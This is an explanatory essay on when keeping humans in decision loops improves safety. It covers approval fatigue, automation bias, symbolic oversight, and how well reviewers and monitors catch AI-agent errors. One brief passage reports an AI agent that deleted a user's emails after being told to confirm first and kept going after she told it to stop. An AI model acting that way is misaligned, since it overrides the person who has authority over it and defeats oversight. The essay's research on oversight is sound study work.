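# When deliberately keeping humans in the work loop is a sound safety strategy

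## What keeping humans in the work loop means, and the argument for it

Keeping humans in the work loop means leaving a task or decision to people even though a machine could do it. Groups have done this for centuries to catch mistakes, to protect a trade or a way of life, or to make sure that somebody can still say no. They often defend the practice on safety grounds. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the people in the loop can do and whether the group can sustain the practice.

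Suppose software in a benefits office picks out claims that look fraudulent, and the office stops a payment only when a clerk presses a key. One clerk has pressed the key every time for a year. Another has refused several times, after phoning claimants and finding that the software had mixed them up with somebody else. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision is still solely automated in law if someone routinely applies a machine's profiles "without any actual influence on the result". Approving every case doesn't prove that the first clerk fails to check them, because the software may have been right each time. To find out, the office would have to look for wrong accusations that the clerk approved.

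### In, on and outside the loop

A work loop is the cycle of deciding, acting and checking that people or machines follow to carry out a task. In the benefits office, a person or machine decides that a claim looks wrong, acts by stopping the payment, and later checks whether the claim really was wrong.

A human is in the loop when they must act or give approval before each step takes effect. A human is on the loop when they watch an automated process and can intervene, but the process runs without their approval. Humans are outside the loop when nobody can stop or change a decision before it takes effect.

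*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Its test is whether the process still produces a decision without the person. For example, a clerk is a gate if the software needs their approval to stop a payment, and a switch if the software stops the payment after ten minutes unless they object. The two screens might look almost the same, but while the clerk is at lunch, only the second system can stop a payment.

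One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on it for the route, and outside it during emergency braking. Baum and Laux would still count a driver who can adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand as on the loop, along with an auditor who reads the logs every week, because both can change how the process behaves later. That is a sensible way to classify supervision of a whole process, but later changes do little for the claimant whose payment has already stopped. For any human check, it therefore helps to ask which decisions the person can still change.

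Being in the loop is often no safer than being on it. Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing, while a well-prepared person with a working switch may give better protection. They add that someone whose action the process needs becomes part of it and may lose the distance needed to criticize it.

### What counts as a retained human step

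A retained human step is a task or decision that a group chooses to keep for people. This differs from banning a technology, because machines may do the rest of the work. In *Keep humans in the loop*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, McKernon and Shovelain suggest that even someone who dislikes all military drones should probably favour remote-controlled ones over fully automated ones. An army that did this would still fly drones, but a person would control them.

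Slow adoption can at first look to outsiders like a decision to keep humans in the loop. One practitioner interviewed about the energy industry for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. That may be a good plan, but a company following it is testing a machine and has not decided to keep the step for people.

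Keeping humans in the loop to protect jobs is harder to tell apart from doing so for safety, because the same person may serve both purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons lawmakers might want a human in an automated decision. One is the "warm body" role, which exists to preserve jobs, so how well the person performs hardly matters. Doctors kept in the loop for this reason might injure more patients than the machine would, and human truck drivers might cause more accidents and make shipping more expensive. As a rough test, if the group would give up the human step provided the worker were paid the same without it, the step was there to protect the wage.

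### What the step may protect

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the human to do, so nobody can judge whether the human is doing it. Several of the nine roles they list for the human have little to do with safety, such as showing respect to the person a decision affects or proving that the authorities have done something. Four purposes do bear on safety.

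The most familiar reason to keep humans in the loop is to get *correct decisions*. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of those fraud findings wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and a check that leaves 44% of accusations wrong is still a bad one. Michigan nevertheless agreed, after a class action, to involve a person in every fraud determination.

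A human step may also give *results the public can verify*, meaning that outsiders can check the result for themselves, as they can when they watch officials count paper ballots. Crootof and colleagues describe a related role that falls short of this, in which a person gives reasons for a decision so that those affected can accept or contest it. They warn that the person may invent the reasons after the decision.

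*The ability to carry on without the machine* matters on the rare days when the machine fails. The usual example is the pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive. On an ordinary day, the person may add nothing, or even do the work slightly worse than the machine, so a study of ordinary days would find no benefit from keeping a human in the loop.

The remaining purpose is to preserve *people's power to refuse*. McKernon and Shovelain use "loop" broadly, to cover systems of government, production and education as well as single tasks. They argue that people inside these systems hold back the worst outcomes because they can object. Workers may refuse to do something likely to hurt themselves or others. A government that fights with autonomous machines depends less on people's willingness to fight. McKernon and Shovelain also argue that a person's position in the system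 matters. Automating solitary work such as data entry changes little, but replacing someone who connects many other people can cut those people off from one another.

The argument relies on ordinary empathy, though McKernon and Shovelain grant that people are not purely selfless or kind. They support the argument with examples but don't test it. The closest role in Crootof and colleagues' list is "friction", where slow humans hold up a fast process, but delay differs from refusal because a slow official may still sign.

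A person can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A clerk who is less accurate than the software may still be worth keeping in case the software fails. The public can't verify the work of even an excellent reviewer if it is done in private.

### Whose control, and whose safety

People who want to keep a human step often say they want to keep control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it.

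"Control" can mean at least three things. Control of a machine means that an operator can stop it or change its course. Control of a trade means that the people who practise it decide how the work is done and on what terms. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, were fighting for this kind of control. Control of a community means that its members decide which tools suit their way of life, as the Amish do. Control of a machine doesn't guarantee control of a trade, since a mill owner could have perfect control of a loom whose use had just deprived the weavers of their trade.

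Safety has the same ambiguity. A soldier's power to refuse an order protects the people the order would have harmed, but it may weaken an army that counts on obedience. A claim that a human step "makes things safer" is incomplete without saying who gains and who bears the risk.

### The argument and its five conditions

Set out step by step, the case for a retained human step has five premises:

1. People can see what matters in time to act on it.
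2. They can change the outcome.
3. They are willing to.
4. The group can bear the cost while others automate.
5. The rule survives pressure to drop it.

The conclusion that the step makes the group safer depends on all five. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice they affect one another. A burdensome step creates pressure, which makes people less willing to use the power they have.

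The premises about sight, power and willingness draw on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). It argues that a person needs four things to reduce the risks of an automated system: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control here means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive during a dull job, so it belongs partly with seeing in time and partly with willingness. The paper also ties power, knowledge and self-control to moral responsibility. If that is right, an employer who withholds any of these three from a clerk cannot fairly leave the clerk with the blame.

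In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recounts the case. American accident investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time. They also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep the driver watching.

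Even an attentive person can't check a machine's conclusion if that conclusion is all they can see. A radiologist can compare the software's marks with the mammogram itself, but a clerk who sees only a risk score has nothing to compare it with. Even when people can see the evidence, they tend to go along with the machine, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

Humans in the loop need the power to change the outcome. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option" when people only seem to have influence, as with a stop button that does not work.

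Human oversight depends on people being willing to intervene. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and often issued debt notices where the two differed. According to EDPS, staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so, but managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

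Human oversight is real only if people can see what the AI is doing, have the power to intervene, and are willing to do so. These conditions can weaken on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task without instructions for each, wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Cost and pressure also determine whether oversight lasts, because a group can have capable and willing people in place and still lose them.

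Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve individual trades. If a single firm adopted this rule on its own, its rivals' computers would take the best trades while its staff were still reading the screen, and the firm would soon drop the rule or leave the market. Requiring every firm to follow the rule would prevent this, because none would fall behind the others for doing so. McKernon and Shovelain describe the same problem among countries that cut taxes to attract business and all end up with lower rates than they wanted.

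The burden of a human step also depends on how widely the group applies it. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, calls for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts that lighter checks may be enough elsewhere. Requiring human approval only for dangerous decisions is far less burdensome for an office than requiring it for every decision.

**Surviving pressure.** Users sometimes switch off a rule that nobody has abolished. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. Among experienced users the figure was over 40%, so the rule that a person approves every action was failing.

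It is less clear that safety suffered. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which looks like a move from being in the loop to being on it. However, the technology outlet The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, judged that they did not intervene much more often. Anthropic responded to the fatigue of constant prompts with a mode, described in *Trustworthy agents*, in which the user reviews and approves the agent's whole plan before it acts and can still step in afterwards. Whether this protects as much as approving each action depends on whether the dangerous choices show up in the plan.

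Law can keep humans in the loop where habit would not. Most of the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* who discussed this expected humans to move gradually from in the loop to on the loop. The exception came from defence surveillance, where national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions and developers may not relax that rule however good the system becomes.

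## When a human check catches errors

In the benefits office, the clerk who approves every fraud accusation and the clerk who phones claimants hold the same position in the loop. To stop a wrong accusation, either of them must look at the case, notice the error, be able to reject the accusation, and then reject it. An error gets through if any of these steps fails, so the chance of stopping it is a product of probabilities:

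P(error stopped) = P(looks) × P(notices, if they look) × P(can act, if they notice) × P(acts, if they can)

Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. An attentive reviewer looks properly at 90% of the wrong ones, notices the mistake in 70% of those, and is then able and willing to correct it 80% of the time. This reviewer stops about half of the errors (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5), or about 5 of the 10. A hurried reviewer with rates of 30%, 50% and 40% stops 6% of them, or fewer than one.

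Both reviewers are imaginary, but the same multiplication applies to real checks. None of the hurried reviewer's figures looks hopeless by itself, but improving only one achieves little. If a manager got this reviewer to look at 90% of the cases and changed nothing else, the check would still stop fewer than 2 errors in 10.

A reviewer can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. If the attentive reviewer mistakenly overrules 1% of the 990 correct decisions, they add about 10 errors while removing 5. The review can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are much worse than the ones it adds. For example, a false accusation of fraud may leave somebody unable to pay their rent, which is worse than the office losing a payment to a fraud it missed.

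### Approval fatigue

AI coding agents provide unusually good data on whether people check what they approve, because the agents ask for permission many times a day and the software records the answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%, which is an override rate (the share of machine recommendations that people change or reject) of 3%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and they probably also read it more closely than the fiftieth request to run a command.

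To measure how closely people read the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because there have been so many.

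Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model allows or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 and allowed 116. The testers had refused only 6 of those 116, so requiring their approval as well would have stopped only 6 more commands, leaving 110.

Anthropic published this comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic's engineers had earlier tried auto mode on 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped during employees' work, and it missed 17% of them. They wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The experiment shows how badly typical reviewers do under a stream of requests, but it doesn't rule out that some reviewers could do better.

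Surveys suggest that the problem extends well beyond careless users. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. So did 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, which shows that many who checked the code carefully did not check the agent's actions as closely. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more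 requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

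Looking more closely at an agent's request for approval does not help when the request lacks the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

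### Why rare errors slip through

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures made to resemble X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

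Many real dangers are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used records from a game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Haste may explain some of these misses. In an earlier experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, so they had sometimes seen the object but answered too quickly.

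As a machine improves, the person checking it therefore catches a smaller share of its errors. By Wolfe's figures, a reviewer of 1,000 pictures would find 84 targets if there were 100, but only 7 if there were 10. If the targets are the machine's errors, the better machine is still worth having, because 3 errors get through instead of 16. But the reviewer does the same amount of work to catch a twelfth as many errors.

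Some human checks catch a much larger share of errors than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps partly because the errors are less rare. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately stopped 59.7% of the overreaching actions. They had only 18 requests to review, all for familiar tasks, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find a single bad command in a long session.

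Radiologists are also sensitive to how often they find something. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used archived mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish hospital, half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the hospital's radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same images as one batch caught 81%, probably because they came to expect cancer. They also raised many more false alarms, clearing only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% in the original readings. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the two readings and the original readers could see patients' histories.

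### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, the habit of going along with the machine, can persist even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Both make even careful reviewers less likely to notice an error.

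*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside scores that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested score was right, the radiologists gave the correct score about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, so even the experts lost almost half their accuracy.

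A smaller experiment found a stronger effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" 23% of the time, down from 63% without the marks. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. With only three readers at each level, this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false marks.

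Following an AI's advice can correct some human errors and cause others in the same set of cases. When the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study reread mammograms with AI marks, they correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, but caught only 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. They missed 39 cancers they had previously found and caught 16 they had previously missed. They were more likely to drop a correct suspicion because of the AI when the signs of cancer were subtle.

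Having the system explain its answers and telling people to check harder both work poorly as remedies for automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, so telling them to check harder has the least effect where checking takes the most time and skill.

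Open-ended work is especially hard to verify. In breast screening, a biopsy can eventually show whether the radiologist or the machine was right. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that there is no comparable test for a written analysis. A machine's summary of a police investigation may mislead by leaving out the evidence that mattered, even if every fact in it is true, and a reviewer who checks it sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong.

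### Acting on a doubt

Somebody who notices an error may still let it through. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with deliberately wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment to match the AI's wrong estimate.

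A human check can also fail when the person tries to intervene but can't. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only text for the agent to interpret, and nothing outside the agent enforced them.

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov's. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet satellites that detected American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

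Petrov had several reasons for doubt that did not depend on the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Colleagues who watched the satellites' visual images could not see a missile. Ground radar was an entirely separate check, but it could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon. It detected none, which confirmed his judgement minutes after he had made it. In later interviews, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

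The case shows how much a reviewer gains from evidence the machine did not supply. It is less clear what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, because his superiors would have decided whether to retaliate and might have waited for the radar. People also remember Petrov because he was right, so his story cannot show how often a duty officer would make the right call.

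### Do people and machines do better together?

Adding a human check does not always improve results, even though two chances to be right seem better than one. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were largest in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, showed gains.

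The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI did, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's own. This is probably because people who know the task well can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who know less overrule it when it is right.

Most of the systems in those experiments are now obsolete, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, which makes the unfavourable case more common. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76% on diagnosing written cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage disappeared when a doctor used it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care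 Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' decisions about patient care, and suggests that training and better-designed collaboration may increase the benefit.

The most convincing success comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them, so a person still read every mammogram.

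The AI-supported readers detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Fewer cancers were found between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez notes that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

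The trial is good evidence for moving human attention to the cases that need it, but weaker evidence for keeping a human in every case, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The remaining radiologist may have caught the AI's errors or added new ones. The trial's results also don't contradict the 2024 experiment in which AI marks made radiologists miss cancers, since that experiment used an artificial batch in which half the women were ill.

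### How many clean cases justify a looser check

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, which began in October 2026, has a schedule for gradually reducing human review. An AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the prescriptions only after they are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

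Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the physicians can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500, the limit is about 0.6%, which would still allow 60 bad prescriptions in 10,000.

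The rule also holds only if the physicians notice every error. The attentive reviewer from the earlier example looks at 90% of errors and notices 70% of those, so they would spot 63%. For them, a clean run of 100 rules out only error rates above about 5%. The hurried reviewer spots 15%, so the same clean run is compatible with an error rate of nearly 20%. A poor check therefore lets errors through and also makes the record look clean, which seems to justify relaxing the check.

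Future cases must also resemble past ones. Five hundred patients may not include anyone with a rare allergy, and an update to the AI could make the earlier record irrelevant. An error rate of up to 0.6% may be acceptable for a few acne creams while sampling continues, but 500 clean cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

### Making a check stronger

Reviewers can judge before they see the machine's answer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a judge who must write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. If the two diverge, the system prompts the judge to reconcile them. This prevents anchoring and helps keep the reviewer in practice. But it means doing the work twice, which removes much of the reason for using a machine, so it suits a small number of serious decisions. It also requires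 a reviewer who can do the task alone. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

*Planting known errors* lets an organization measure how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. It can also keep people alert by making errors less rare, and airport X-ray machines do this by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. However, raising the share of errors in a batch of 1,000 decisions from 1% to 10% would take 100 planted errors, and each would have to be removed before it did any harm. The Swedish radiologists who became more alert to cancer also raised more false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to satisfy it. Reviewers could learn to recognize planted errors without getting better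 at finding real ones.

*Sampling* lets a reviewer check fewer decisions more carefully. A random sample of 100 from the 1,000 decisions would contain one error on average, and the attentive reviewer would have about a 50% chance of stopping it. That is nearly as good as the hurried reviewer's result on all 1,000, with a tenth of the files to read and a much better estimate of the error rate. If the office could pick out the 100 riskiest decisions, and these contained 8 of the 10 errors, the attentive reviewer would stop about 4. But the office would need to know where the risk lies, and a machine that assigns high confidence to wrong answers may rank its worst mistakes among the safe cases.

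People can also decide in advance which actions need their approval, but they may not do this well. Yan had one group write standing rules for the agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They then let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who only reviewed actions one at a time.

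*Rotation and breaks* address fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between tasks and sharing long or dangerous jobs among several people. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17% to 5% as their sessions went on, which suggests that shorter sessions would help. But a new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing, and rest can only restore the attention that people began with. Even near the start of their sessions, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

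## When human approval is a formality

Oversight is symbolic when a human step is formally present but almost never changes an outcome, even when the outcome is wrong. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and traces it to reviewers who lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge for themselves. Breaks and shorter sessions can help a tired reviewer, but they achieve little when an office has set up the review so that even a rested expert would change almost nothing.

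### How a check becomes symbolic

Human approval can become a formality without anyone intending it. Suppose a benefits office sincerely requires a clerk to approve every fraud accusation. A careful check takes 15 minutes, so two clerks can do about 60 a day between them. Then the office buys software that produces 400 accusations a day. If it hires no more clerks and still wants every accusation sent out by the evening, the clerks have just over two minutes for each. They still have to approve every accusation, but they no longer have time to phone anyone to check it.

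Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has pointed to the same problem in the human review of Gmail account bans. He said that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

A clerk who sees only a risk score could not check it even with more time. For longer pieces of machine work, the reviewer may have the evidence, but reading it can take as long as doing the job. Relins and Birks argue that this makes human review of AI-written analysis incoherent. To notice what a case summary leaves out, a police reviewer must do the work that the force bought the system to avoid. The argument is strongest for omissions. Other errors are much quicker to check than to avoid. For example, a reviewer can check a witness's quote against the original statement in a minute.

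Disagreeing also tends to be harder for the reviewer than agreeing. Approval may take one click, while a rejection requires a written justification and perhaps a conversation with a manager about missed targets. Clerks are also more exposed to blame when they wrongly overrule the software than when they wrongly agree with it, because they can't point to its recommendation in their defense. The institution benefits from the signature even if the clerk checked nothing, because it now has a named person who approved the decision.

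### Poland's profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could get. Clerks completed a 24-item questionnaire for each person. Eight answers came from existing records, and the clerk chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. The software scored the answers with a formula that the clerk could not see and recommended a profile.

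Clerks made the final decision, but *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that they corrected fewer than 4% of the profiles. They had to justify their choice only if it differed from the software's.

People in profile II could apply for training, subsidised jobs and other programmes, while people in profile III could not join any of the regular ones. About a third of the unemployed were in profile III, according to the German research institute HIIG. They also had no right of appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

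The law required profiles to suit people's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of the unemployed in profile II and 20% in each of the others. The 4% correction rate is therefore unlikely to mean that the software was nearly always right. The ministry later changed the targets to 70% for profile II and 15% for each of the others, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed. One adjustment by the ministry could therefore change more people's profiles than all the clerks' corrections.

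The 4% also leaves out some of the judgement Polish clerks exercised. Some changed answers in the questionnaire to influence the profile, which did not count as a correction. A government evaluation found that 44% of job-centre staff considered the tool useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). GISWatch also reports that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

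The system ended because people outside the job centres challenged it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against it and persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled against the profiling rules on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation rather than a statute set out which personal data the job centres could use.

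### Michigan's fraud accusations

MIDAS, the Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud, allows a rough comparison between decisions with and without staff. The well-known figure that 93% of its accusations were wrong comes from an early review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The final count was somewhat lower. It appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

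| How the agency had decided the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly called it fraud, because the people who received the money had not meant to cheat.

The investigators may have caught most of the false accusations even though 44% of those in the table were false, because the table includes only accusations that survived their review. If the cases sent to investigators were like the others, 85 of every 100 accusations would have been false and 15 true. If the investigators dropped only false accusations, they must have dropped about 73 of the 85 to reach 44%, leaving 12 false and 15 true. However, the agency did not explain in its announcement how it chose those cases,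 and if investigators received the ones with the best evidence, they may have added little.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency wrongly accused people of fraud in almost 10,000 cases that had gone to an investigator. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had taken a person's wages for a three-month quarter and averaged them over every week of that quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have been earning throughout the quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

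An investigator who carefully applied the averaging rule would have confirmed the false accusation. The investigator would have needed the authority to reject the rule, or at least to ask the employer for weekly figures, to prevent it. A further 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Investigators might have prevented many of those by phoning the claimant first.

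### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli army chose people to bomb in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

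The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

The officers were anonymous, and the army has not released review records that could settle the dispute. If the officers' account is right, the checks were poorly designed as well as brief. Confirming that a target is male catches women whom the system has marked by mistake, but an officer who followed this procedure perfectly could still approve the killing of a man who was marked because he has the same name as a militant or uses a phone that once belonged to one.

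### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

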